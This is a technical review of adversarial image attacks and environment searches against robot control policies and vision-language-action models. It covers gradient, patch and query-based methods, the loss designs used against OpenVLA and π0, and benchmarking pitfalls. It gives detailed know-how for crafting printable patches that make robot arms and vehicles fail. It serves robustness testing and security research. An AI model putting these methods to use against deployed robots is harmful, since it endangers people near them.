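# Adversarial perception inputs and environment search for robots: methods, failure modes and transfer to hardware

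## The robot's control loop, and how an attack or a search is set up

A robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Engineers usually judge a policy by running it many times on a fixed set of tasks and counting how often it completes them. A policy that does well on this test can still fail when a small printed patch or an odd object enters the camera's view, or when the light changes. Red teaming is the deliberate search for conditions under which a system fails, and it includes two families of methods. Gradient-based attacks compute an adversarial example, an input that an optimiser has adjusted until the model makes a mistake. Environment searches instead vary the environment parameters, which are the numbers that define a test scene, such as object poses, light, camera position and friction.

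Research on adversarial images goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Attacks on robots followed within a few years; the survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, lists a 2017 attack on the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub. Environment search grew out of safety-critical engineering. Developers of aircraft collision-avoidance software, and later of self-driving cars, could not wait for rare accidents to happen in ordinary trials, so they varied simulated encounters until the system failed.

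### Once round the loop

A camera takes a picture, the policy turns it into a motor command, the arm moves, and the next picture shows a changed scene. This cycle is called the closed loop, and one complete run of a policy on a task is called a rollout. When a robot makes an error, it moves at least its own arm and has to continue from the changed scene, whereas an image classifier's error on one photograph doesn't affect how it classifies the next.

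Suppose a gripper should travel in a straight line towards a bowl, and one misread image sends it 2 cm to the side. Let $e_t$ be the sideways error at step $t$, and let

$$e_{t+1} = \rho\, e_t + w_t ,$$

where $w_t$ is any fresh error in the command and $\rho$ describes how the loop responds to the error already there. If the policy corrects a fifth of the offset at each step, $\rho = 0.8$, and after ten steps 2 mm remain. If the unfamiliar view from the side makes the policy steer a little further away each time, say $\rho = 1.1$, the same 2 cm grow to 5 cm in ten steps and 13 cm in twenty. A patch that stays in view is worse, because it adds a fresh error at every step. With 2 cm per step the forgiving loop levels off at 10 cm, enough to miss a bowl, and the unforgiving one passes 30 cm by the tenth step.

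Control theorists call a system stable if it damps disturbances. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) defines stability by a bound on the gap between two trajectories. The gap is at most a constant times the initial gap, shrinking by a factor $\rho < 1$ per step, plus the gaps between their commands, each of which fades at the same rate. Even if the machine is stable, errors can still grow when a learned policy controls it. Most manipulation policies learn by imitating human demonstrations, and Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator can accumulate error exponentially in the length of the task, even if both the machine and the demonstrator damp disturbances. This is a worst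 case that relies on specially constructed systems. In their experiments, policies that commit to several actions at once did much better.

Such a batch of actions is called an action chunk. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunks prevent exponential growth in error where the machine is stable without feedback. A robot arm is roughly stable in this way when a low-level controller pulls it towards each commanded position. However, the robot uses no new image until the chunk ends, so it carries out the whole chunk even if the image it started from was misleading.

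An attack can still cause failures after it ends. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) put an adversarial patch, an image region optimised to disturb a model, into the camera views of a simulated arm and removed it two seconds after it first took effect. With clean images again, the policy completed only 36.2% of the episodes, against 95.7% after a random patch of the same size. No object had left the workspace, but the arm was in a position from which the policy could no longer finish in time.

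The form of the command matters too. Some policies output a displacement ("2 cm left of here"), others an absolute pose for the hand. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a miscalibrated arm that executes every command in a slightly rotated frame. Success fell from 96.6% to 67.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs displacements, and from 97.6% to 96.8% for X-VLA, which outputs absolute poses. Their explanation is that an absolute goal lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error, while errors in displacements can add up. The two models also differ in other ways, so the command format is a likely cause, but its effect has not been isolated.

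### From images to actions

In older, modular robots, a detector locates an object such as a cup, a planner computes a path, and a controller follows it. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, trace the shift from this design, in which learning was confined to single components, to policies that map sensor readings directly to actions. The modular design gives an attacker a clear target because a detection is either right or wrong, but a false detection does harm only if the planner acts on it. A direct policy's visible output is the action, with no intermediate detection to falsify or check.

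The direct policies in most recent studies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. A related type, the world action model, also predicts how the scene will evolve and uses that prediction to generate actions. Two ways of producing the action are common.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenVLA, an open model that many attacks target, decodes actions token by token. An action has seven components: three shifts of the hand, three rotations, and the gripper's state, open or closed. The range of each shift and rotation is divided into 256 equal bins, and the model picks one bin after another, much as a language model picks words. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack has to move the choice many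 bins away, because a change to the next bin barely changes the movement.

Flow matching produces all the numbers of an action chunk together, starting from random noise $a_0$. Given the image and the instruction, the network outputs a velocity $v$, the direction in which to move the numbers. The program then takes a short step, $a_{s+h} = a_s + h\,v(a_s, s, \text{image}, \text{instruction})$, and repeats until $s$ reaches 1. In training, the network learns velocities that turn noise into the demonstrator's actions. The same image can therefore lead to different actions, depending on the noise. *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* (2026), a study of this starting noise, found that the same noise sample biased the actions in a similar direction across different tasks. Correcting for the bias raised the success rate of π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence, from 93.8% to 98.6% on a standard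 benchmark. An attack that lowers such a policy's success rate by five points is therefore hard to tell from an unlucky draw of noise, unless the tests with and without the attack use the same noise or average over many draws.

### One optimisation problem

Let $\pi$ be the policy and $J$ its expected task performance, in most studies the probability that a rollout ends in success. Let $\delta$ be a change to the image and $\theta$ the environment parameters. Both families of methods try to solve

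$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta,\; \theta \in \Theta} J(\pi;\, \delta, \theta).$$

An image attack chooses $\delta$ while $\theta$ is fixed or drawn at random, and an environment search chooses $\theta$ with $\delta = 0$. The sets $\Delta$ and $\Theta$ limit the allowed values of $\delta$ and $\theta$. Without these limits the problem is trivial, because a black image defeats any camera-based policy and no arm can lift a bowl bolted to the table.

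For images, the limit is usually on the size of the change. Either no pixel may change by more than, say, 8 of its 255 brightness levels, or the pixels may change freely within a small region. Wu and colleagues used a square of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. Changes to the environment must instead be plausible, which is harder to specify. In one workable version, Cui and colleagues vary eleven properties of the robot's set-up within stated ranges, such as a camera twisted by 2 to 25 degrees or a table 1 to 10 cm too high or too low. They check that the goal stays visible to the camera and that each altered condition is still solvable, either by a controller that knows the fault or by at least one of the tested models. They use a fixed grid of conditions rather than a search, but a search needs the same checks, or it will return impossible tasks as its best results.

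$J$ is hard to minimise directly because each estimate takes many rollouts, and each rollout yields only success or failure. Image attacks therefore tend to optimise a proxy, such as the error in the predicted action on recorded frames, and measure success rates afterwards. The proxy can be a poor guide to the failure rate. Wang and colleagues compared two attacks on the forward-backward component of the hand's motion. The attacks produced action errors of 21.0% and 14.1% of the possible maximum, yet both made 99.8% of rollouts fail. When they forced one of the rotations to a false value, only 67.6% failed, since many of the tasks do not depend on that rotation.

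The attacker's access to the model also limits what a method can do. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which give the direction in which to change each pixel. With black-box access, the attacker can only supply inputs and observe outputs, or build the attack on a surrogate model that they can inspect and hope it transfers to the target. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a gray-box case, in which the attacker knows the architecture or part of the robot's state. Most work assumes white-box access, including 20 of the 29 attacks on camera-based perception that Li and colleagues tabulate.

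An untargeted attack succeeds if the robot fails in any way. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong action, which is harder to achieve and verify. The targeted attack of Wang and colleagues is designed to drive chosen components of the action to zero, but they report the share of failed tasks. A rate near 100% shows that the arm almost always failed its task, but it could have failed without doing what the attacker chose.

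A tester and an attacker can run the same computation, but they work under different limits and use the result differently. An attacker may be able to stick a printed sheet on a wall but cannot alter the gripper's friction, and needs one input that works reliably. A tester who owns the robot has the weights, can set every simulator parameter, and gains more from finding twenty different failures than from finding the same one twenty times. In their survey, Liu and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between security, which concerns deliberate adversaries, and safety, which also covers misperception without an adversary; the collision may look the same in both cases. A tester therefore also needs to know how probable the failure is in ordinary use, which the minimum of $J$ does not show.

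### LIBERO and its four suites

Much of the evidence on manipulation comes from one simulated benchmark. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built 130 tabletop tasks for a Franka Panda arm, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by a human operator. Their aim was to study how robots learn one task after another, and the attack literature took the benchmark over for a different purpose. It mostly uses four suites of ten tasks:

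- Spatial: the arm puts a black bowl on a plate, and has to pick the right one of two identical bowls by its location.
- Object: the arm picks up a different item in each task, such as a bottle of ketchup, and puts it in a basket.
- Goal: the objects and their layout stay the same, and only the instruction changes ("turn on the stove", "put the bowl on the plate").
- Long: the tasks have several stages, for instance placing two different mugs on two different plates.

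The simulator determines success by checking logical conditions on the scene, such as whether the bowl is on the plate. The usual protocol runs each task from 50 fixed starting states, which makes 500 rollouts per suite and 2,000 in all. A rollout that exceeds its step limit counts as a failure. For LIBERO-Plus, an extension that alters the same tasks, *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) gives limits of 220 to 520 steps depending on the suite. The success rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, such as an arm that freezes and one that sweeps everything off the table, and a rollout may still count as a success if the arm knocks over a bottle on its way to the goal.

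Unaltered LIBERO is also close to solved. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% for its model, and 82.5% for the same model on LIBERO-Plus, which changes viewpoint, lighting, layout and four other factors. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, reached 91.7% on unaltered LIBERO without training a policy. Their program looks up the most similar moments in the demonstrations and blends the actions that followed. On a sample of LIBERO-Plus it scored 82.4%, while π0-FAST, a trained VLA with 90.6% on the original tasks, dropped to 25.7%. A policy can therefore score high on LIBERO by doing little more than replaying the demonstrations, and the score predicts poorly what the policy will do once the scene changes.

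### Baselines and random controls

A failure rate under attack means little without the same policy's failure rate on the same tasks without the attack. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one attack raised the failure rate to 100% on both the Object and Long suites. The rates without any attack were 11.6% and 46.3%, so the attack added about 88 percentage points on Object and 54 on Long.

A clean baseline is not enough, because any patch covers part of the view and looks unfamiliar. The remedy is a control with random content of the same size in the same place. Wu and colleagues ran all three conditions on two related models:

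| Model and suite | Clean success | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 91.0% | 80.0% | 9.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 94.0% | 95.0% | 20.0% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 54.2% | 24.2% | 0.8% |

The optimised pattern causes nearly all of OpenVLA-OFT's performance loss. For the older OpenVLA, the random patch alone accounts for 30 of the 53 points lost. Without that control, researchers would have attributed those 30 points to the attack.

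The random pattern that an attack is compared with also needs a definition, because a mild one makes any attack look stronger than it is. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) compared several patterns on a VLA with fixed weights, all under the same limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel. Noise that moved each pixel up or down at random raised the error of the VLA's actions by 66%. Shifting the colour of whole tiles raised it by 27%, and a pattern designed for a different purpose changed it by 3.8%.

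Wu and colleagues also added random errors directly to the robot's actions, matched in size to those the patch had caused. After two seconds, 89.9% of episodes were still recoverable, or 87.0% when the error always pointed the same way, compared with 36.2% for the patch. Neither the size of the errors nor their persistence in one direction explains the gap, and the experiment does not identify what does.

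Environment tests need the same discipline. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) changes one factor at a time, at one of three strengths, and keeps the task, the random seed and the success check fixed. It groups the changes by where they enter the loop, which can be in vision, language, the robot's sense of its own position, the action, or the scene. The entry point matters because Cui and colleagues found that noise in the arm position reported to the policy did no measurable harm, while the same kind of noise in the controller's own estimate, at 2 cm, cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Spatial suite from 96% to 47%.

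Papers also calculate the attack success rate, the share of runs in which an attack achieves its goal, from different totals. Some count all runs, while others count only those the policy would have completed without the attack. The random patch on OpenVLA counts as successful in 76% of all runs, but it lowers the policy's success rate by 55% relative to clean runs. At a success rate near 90%, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points either way with 2,000 rollouts and about 6 with 100. Each LIBERO suite has only ten tasks, so even a precise figure describes a small set of scenes.

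## Computing adversarial images and patches

A gradient-based attack needs a quantity to push, such as the error in a steering command, and a way to work out how each pixel affects it. The simplest case is a linear controller that multiplies the brightness $x_i$ of each of 10,000 pixels by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the products:

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{10\,000} w_i x_i .$$

Let brightness run from 0 to 1 and the command $u$ from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and let every weight be either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, about 5 of 255 brightness levels. To produce the sharpest right turn, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel contributes 0.02 × 0.001, so all 10,000 pixels together move the command by 0.2, a tenth of its range. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions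 cancel. The sum of $n$ random signs typically has a size of about $\sqrt{n}$, here 100, so the command moves by about 0.002.

### One gradient step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to explain why image classifiers are so easy to mislead. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and average weight magnitude $m$, a worst-case change of $\varepsilon$ per input moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

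A neural network is not linear, but close to an image $x$ its loss $L$, the number that measures how wrong the output is, behaves roughly as if it were:

$$L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L .$$

If no $\eta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, each term is largest when $\eta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

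The method takes one backward pass through the network, as in training, but computes gradients for the pixels instead of the weights. In a targeted attack, $L$ measures the distance to the output the attacker wants, so the step decreases $L$ instead of increasing it. The method is exact for a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues raised that classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read digits altered this much.

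The gap between random and worst-case changes also appears in robot vision. In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) studied the network that the iCub humanoid uses to recognise household objects. Random changes to an image shifted the network's internal features by 0.022 on average. Adversarial changes of the same overall size shifted them by 2.386, about a hundred times as far.

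It is less certain that linearity is the right explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks whose response consists of many linear pieces and found that an image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces. The response also changed pieces more often along the attack direction than along random directions. A gradient computed at the original image therefore stops being accurate partway to the adversarial one.

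The remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this iterated form, projected gradient descent, the reference attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed set after each step. If the limit is per pixel, the projection clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The attack usually starts from a random point in the allowed set. This can be essential for a robot policy, because if the loss is the squared distance from the policy's own action on the unchanged image, its gradient at that image is zero.

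Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attack ended at points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much worse inputs. Their experiments, on small images of digits and objects, cannot rule out an isolated worse input that gradients would never lead to. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the attack as the standard benchmark.

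The extra steps also make attacks on driving policies stronger. In one set of tests in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the iterated attack added about three times as much error as the one-step attack to the path predicted by a small imitation-learned network, and three and a half times as much for a transformer. Many of the false paths were smooth and physically drivable, so a check for jerky motion would not catch them.

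### From an altered image to a printed patch

An attack that changes every pixel slightly requires access to the camera feed. A printed patch changes few pixels but can change each one a lot. In the linear controller, a patch covering 2% of the image changes 200 pixels. If the background is mid-grey, the patch can move each pixel by 0.5, to black or white, and shift the command by 200 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.1. If every covered pixel starts at the opposite extreme from the patch's, each moves by 1 and the shift is 0.2, the same as in the whole-image attack.

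A random black-and-white patch on the grey background shifts the command by about 0.007, so the optimised patch is 14 times as effective. For the full image, the factor was 100. The patch's position also matters, because a real network does not weight all pixels equally. Where the weights are five times as large, the same patch would shift the command by 0.5.

Melis and colleagues confined their attack to one region of the image and left all pixels outside it unchanged. They altered only the label on a detergent bottle until the classifier misidentified the bottle. This simulated a sticker, but they did not print one, and they computed the pattern for a single photograph.

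A usable patch has to work in many scenes. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, defined a pasting operator $A(p, x, l, t)$, which rotates and scales the patch $p$ according to $t$ and places it at location $l$ in image $x$. They then optimised one patch for all images and placements together:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log P(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right],$$

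where $\hat y$ is the label the attacker wants. Each training step draws random photographs and placements, pastes in the patch, and follows the gradient back to the patch's own pixels. Before they added the printed patch, a classifier labelled a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch beside the banana, it reported "toaster" with 99%. As a control they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective.

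Averaging over random views comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who named it expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of changes that may occur between the object and the classifier's input, and solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(\hat y \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right].$$

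The second term penalises visible differences $d$ from the original object, measured after the transformation. For physical objects, $T$ included any rotation, brightness multiplied by 0.5 to 2, colour channels multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3, and camera noise. The team 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface pattern and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and was right in 2. It labelled a baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

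A patch optimised for many views has less effect at each one than a patch made for that view alone. In the linear controller, if the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, moving a patch computed for one position by a single pixel reduces its effect on the command from 0.1 to about 0.007. A patch optimised for the average over 25 positions shifts the command by about 0.016 at each. Real networks respond more evenly to shifted patterns, so the loss is smaller, but Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object. The method does not guarantee any effect for views outside the chosen range.

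The last step is the printer, which cannot reproduce every colour. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, added a non-printability score that Sharif and colleagues had developed for adversarial spectacle frames:

$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat p - p'| .$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern, and $P$ is the set of colours the printer can produce. The product is zero for any colour that matches a printable one, and it grows as the colour moves away from all of them. The full objective is

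$$\min_\delta \; \lambda \lVert M\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\left(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\right).$$

The mask $M$ confines the pattern $\delta$ to chosen parts of a road sign, and $T_i$ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in image $x_i$. The loss $J$ falls as the output of the classifier $f$ approaches the target label $y^*$. The images included real photographs taken from different distances and angles, since synthetic transformations can miss physical effects. To place the mask, the team first optimised a sparse pattern over the whole sign and noted where the largest changes were concentrated.

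A classifier misclassified a stop sign with black and white stickers as a speed limit 45 sign in all stationary test images and in 84.8% of the video frames from an approaching car. These rates depended on cropping the sign manually. The stationary rate fell to 70% when the cropping was partly random.

Printability need not be a separate term in the loss. Athalye's team treated colour error as one more random transformation. Brown's team did not account for colour error, and suggested this might be why their patch fooled a phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

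*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts how Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that printed attacks could work, and how Lu and colleagues objected that they fail under realistic changes of view. After Athalye and Eykholt answered that objection, Lu's group showed that the stop-sign stickers did not fool detectors, which have to find the sign in a whole scene. Eykholt's group then adapted its method to a detector. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) removed the need to compute a new pattern for each type of sign. Patches against vision-language-action models are computed in the same way, with an error in the robot's action as the loss.

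### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can only query a model could change one pixel at a time and observe the loss, but a single gradient of the linear controller would then take about 10,000 queries. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) takes two. It changes all pixels at once by a small amount $c$ in a random pattern $\Delta$ of plus and minus signs, then in the opposite pattern, and estimates

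$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(p + c\Delta) - L(p - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}.$$

For small $c$, this equals the true $g_i$ plus the contributions of all other pixels with random signs. These contributions average to zero over many draws, but in a single draw on an image with 10,000 equally important pixels, their sum is typically about 100 times as large as $g_i$. Two queries therefore show little more than which way to move along one random direction, so the method needs many repetitions to make progress.

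Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used this method to compute a texture for a small sphere that disturbs robot arms. Their loss depends partly on whether the arm completes its task, a yes-or-no result with no useful gradient even if the attacker has the weights. The texture has 49,152 values. They ran 500 iterations for each combination of model and task, with random rotations, scales and colours, and the optimisation took about a week on one A100 processor. The sphere reduced the average success rates of two models, π0 and RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9%. With so few queries per texture value, the search cannot establish how close the texture it finds is to the most harmful one.

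Evolutionary search changes candidates at random and keeps the better ones, without estimating a gradient. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, applied it to a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot whose neural network steers it along a taped track. They looked for noise patterns in the camera image that disturb the steering in many situations.

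First they grouped 16,048 driving images by appearance and by the robot's speed and turning rate, then took one image from each group, which left 51. The turning rate matters because two similar views can require different manoeuvres.

Next they computed an attribution map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the steering. They used integrated gradients, a method that fades an image in from black and averages the gradient along the way. They summed the maps over the 51 images and converted the result into probabilities, so that the search samples influential regions more often. Computing the map requires the network's gradients, so the full method is not a black-box attack, even though the search itself needs only the network's outputs.

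A candidate consists of up to ten circles of random noise, which together cover less than 10% of the image. In each of 1,000 iterations, the program picks a stored candidate and adds, removes, moves or resizes a circle. It applies the result to all 51 images and records the average change in the turning command and the number of altered pixels. The goal is a large change in the command with few altered pixels.

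Since these goals conflict, the program keeps an archive of candidates with different trade-offs instead of a single best one. Suppose one candidate changes the command by 0.30 with 900 pixels and another by 0.20 with 400. Neither is better on both counts, so both stay. A third that changes it by 0.18 with 500 pixels is worse than the second on both counts, so the program discards it. Once the archive exceeds 20 candidates, the program removes one from the most crowded part of the range, which keeps a spread from small, weak candidates to large, strong ones.

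After the search, the team ran every archived pattern in a simulator and counted how many made the rover leave the track. Each version of the search had 30 independent runs:

| Search | Images per candidate | Archive during search | Attribution map | Median success | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-image | 1 | yes | no | 50.0% | 2,920 s |
| Unguided | 51 | no | no | 53.85% | 3,752 s |
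| Multi-image | 51 | yes | no | 57.5% | 4,556 s |
| Full method | 51 | yes | yes | 70.0% | 5,915 s |

The main comparison, 70.0% for the full method against 53.85% for the unguided search, reflects the combined effect of the map and the archive, because the unguided search has neither. The map accounts for the increase from 57.5% to 70.0%, which is statistically significant, while the differences among the other three versions are not. The full method also ran more than 1.5 times as long as the unguided search, which could have tried many more candidates with the extra time.

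The success rate also depends on the sizes of the patterns in the archive, since a search that returns mostly large patterns will cause more failures. A second measure, which is higher for patterns that cause a failure quickly and with few pixels, rose from 0.68 to 0.73 when the team added the map, but this difference fell just short of their threshold for significance. They also tried some of the patterns on a physical rover.

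### Large output changes without failure

The search selected for changes in steering, but even with the full method, about three in ten archived patterns did not drive the simulated rover off the track. A control loop that damps errors can recover from a large one if later images let the policy correct it. The direction of the error also matters, because a wrong turn towards the middle of the track does no harm.

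Other parts of the system can also compensate for an error. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks that hide road signs on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely reason is that many of these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If a patch hid the sign in 90% of frames and the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden through 20 frames only 12% of the time.

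Planners add their own safety margins. In a simulated case in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), false data made another car appear to cut in. The error passed through perception and prediction, but the other car still seemed far enough ahead that the planner kept the same speed.

Small output changes can be more harmful than large ones. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tested a real vehicle with a camera and a laser scanner. Some disturbances of the scanner strongly degraded object detection, yet the vehicle completed the course at every intensity. Another had only a modest effect on detection but ended the run after 10% of the course. In *BadWAM* (2026), a study of attacks on world action models, failures often came from shifts that accumulated over the rollout rather than from a single disastrous action. *ReasonBreak* (2026)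 notes that when a simulated car is already on an unstable path, a further deviation caused by an attack sometimes hides one failure and introduces another.

An attack is more likely to change a robot's behaviour if its design accounts for the robot's motion. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often detectors missed stop signs with adversarial patterns, then used those rates to simulate a car travelling at 25 to 35 miles per hour. None of the patterns made the car run a stop sign, although the most effective had a 71.2% success rate against its detector. With one pattern, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 miles per hour has to brake. The team then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking behaviour and matched the sign's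 size in the training images to realistic viewing distances. These changes raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70%.

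## Patches against policies that turn images into actions

A patch against a stop-sign detector has to change a label, but a patch against a vision-language-action model can target the robot's movement, a step in the computation that produces it, or the features that the model extracts from the image. The choice of target affects how strong the attack is and whether it still works on a model whose internals the attacker cannot access.

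### Losses on the action

The standard attack on a classifier lowers the probability of the correct answer. It also works on OpenVLA's action bins, but it does not distinguish a shift to the next bin from a shift across the whole range. Wang and colleagues therefore designed two losses that take distance into account.

In their untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA), the target for component $i$ is $y^i_{\text{adv}}$, the end of the allowed range that is farther from the correct value. With the patch $\delta$ in the image $x$, the model gives each bin $b$, which stands for the value $y^i_b$, a probability $P^i_b$. The attack minimises the squared distance between the average bin value and the target:

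$$y^i_{\text{soft}} = \sum_b P^i_b(x+\delta)\, y^i_b, \qquad L_{\text{UADA}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \left(y^i_{\text{soft}} - y^i_{\text{adv}}\right)^2 .$$

The average changes smoothly with the pixels, whereas the most probable bin stays the same until another becomes more probable. If the correct movement is 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, the target is −1. One patch moves half of the probability to the next bin, at 0.408. Another moves only a tenth of it, but to −1. The first patch is better by the classifier loss, although the arm would move almost as before. The second is better by the new loss, where lower is better, with 1.59 against 1.97 for the first.

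The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) treats the three shifts of the hand as one direction in space. If $y$ is the correct movement and $\hat y$ the one that the model predicts with the patch in view, the attack minimises

$$L_{\text{UPA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \cos(\hat y, y) + \frac{\beta}{\lVert \hat y - y\rVert_2}\right],$$

with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The first term is lowest when the hand moves in the opposite direction, and the second falls as the predicted movement gets farther from the correct one. The third attack, targeted manipulation (TMA), simply raises the probability of the bin that the attacker wants.

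The team computed one set of patches on the OpenVLA version for LIBERO's Long suite. For a second set they used a version trained on BridgeData V2, a collection of real-world robot recordings. They ran both sets in simulation, although this paper and several later ones call the second set "physical". The failure rates are averages over the four suites:

| Patch | From simulated data | From real-world data |
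|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Classifier loss, three shifts | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| UADA, three shifts | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| TMA, three shifts set to zero | 100% | 86.6% |

The losses are hard to rank from the simulated column because even the classifier loss makes nearly every rollout fail. They differ more in the real-world column, where UADA still makes every rollout fail but UPA, the loss that uses the most geometry, does worse than the classifier loss.

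For the targeted attack, Wang and colleagues chose targets of 0.5, −0.5, 1 and −1 for the forward-backward component of the action. Their supplement reports that, with patches from simulated data, the model's output was within 0.05 to 0.13 of the target, so the patches controlled this component closely. A target of −0.5 made 87.8% of rollouts fail, compared with 74.2% for a target of −1, so a larger forced movement was not necessarily more harmful.

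Some of the patches look like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on so few robots and camera positions that they respond strongly to anything resembling the familiar arm. A later attack, VLA-Hijack, targets the model's visual perception of the robot's own body. A patch that depends on such details should transfer poorly, and the supplement's test on LLaRA, a different robot model, is consistent with this. LLaRA's failure rate rose from 10.0% to at most 16.3% on the easiest of four task levels, and from 66.2% to at most 76.4% on the hardest. The test did not include a random patch for comparison, so part of the increase might have occurred with any patch.

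### Attacking the first denoising step

In a 2026 benchmark by Guo and colleagues, flow-matching models such as π0 withstood simple perturbations far better than models that produce actions token by token. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) attributes this apparent robustness to the attacks used. Earlier methods targeted the finished action or the image features and ignored the ten steps in which π0 turns noise into an action chunk.

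DRIFT instead compares the velocities that the network outputs at a single step $k$ of $K = 10$:

$$L_k(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left\lVert v\!\left(A^{k/K}_{\text{adv}},\, o^{+}\right) - v\!\left(A^{k/K}_{\text{clean}},\, o\right)\right\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $o$ is the policy's normal input, $o^+$ is the same input with the patch in the wrist camera's image, and $A$ is the half-finished action chunk with and without the attack. The optimiser maximises this difference. At $k = 0$ both chunks are still the same noise, so any difference comes directly from the patch, and each iteration needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

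The patch covers 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist image, and sits over the gripper. Since the camera moves with the hand, the patch occupies the same pixels in every frame. Tae and Lee optimised it on 696 frames from the Spatial suite and tested it on all four suites. They define attack success relative to the tasks that the policy completes without a patch. The attack on the first step reached 99.8% on π0, compared with 77.5% for attacking the first three steps together and 79.7% for the first five. A random patch scored 3.7%, and a patch that applied the UADA idea to the finished action scored 13.2%.

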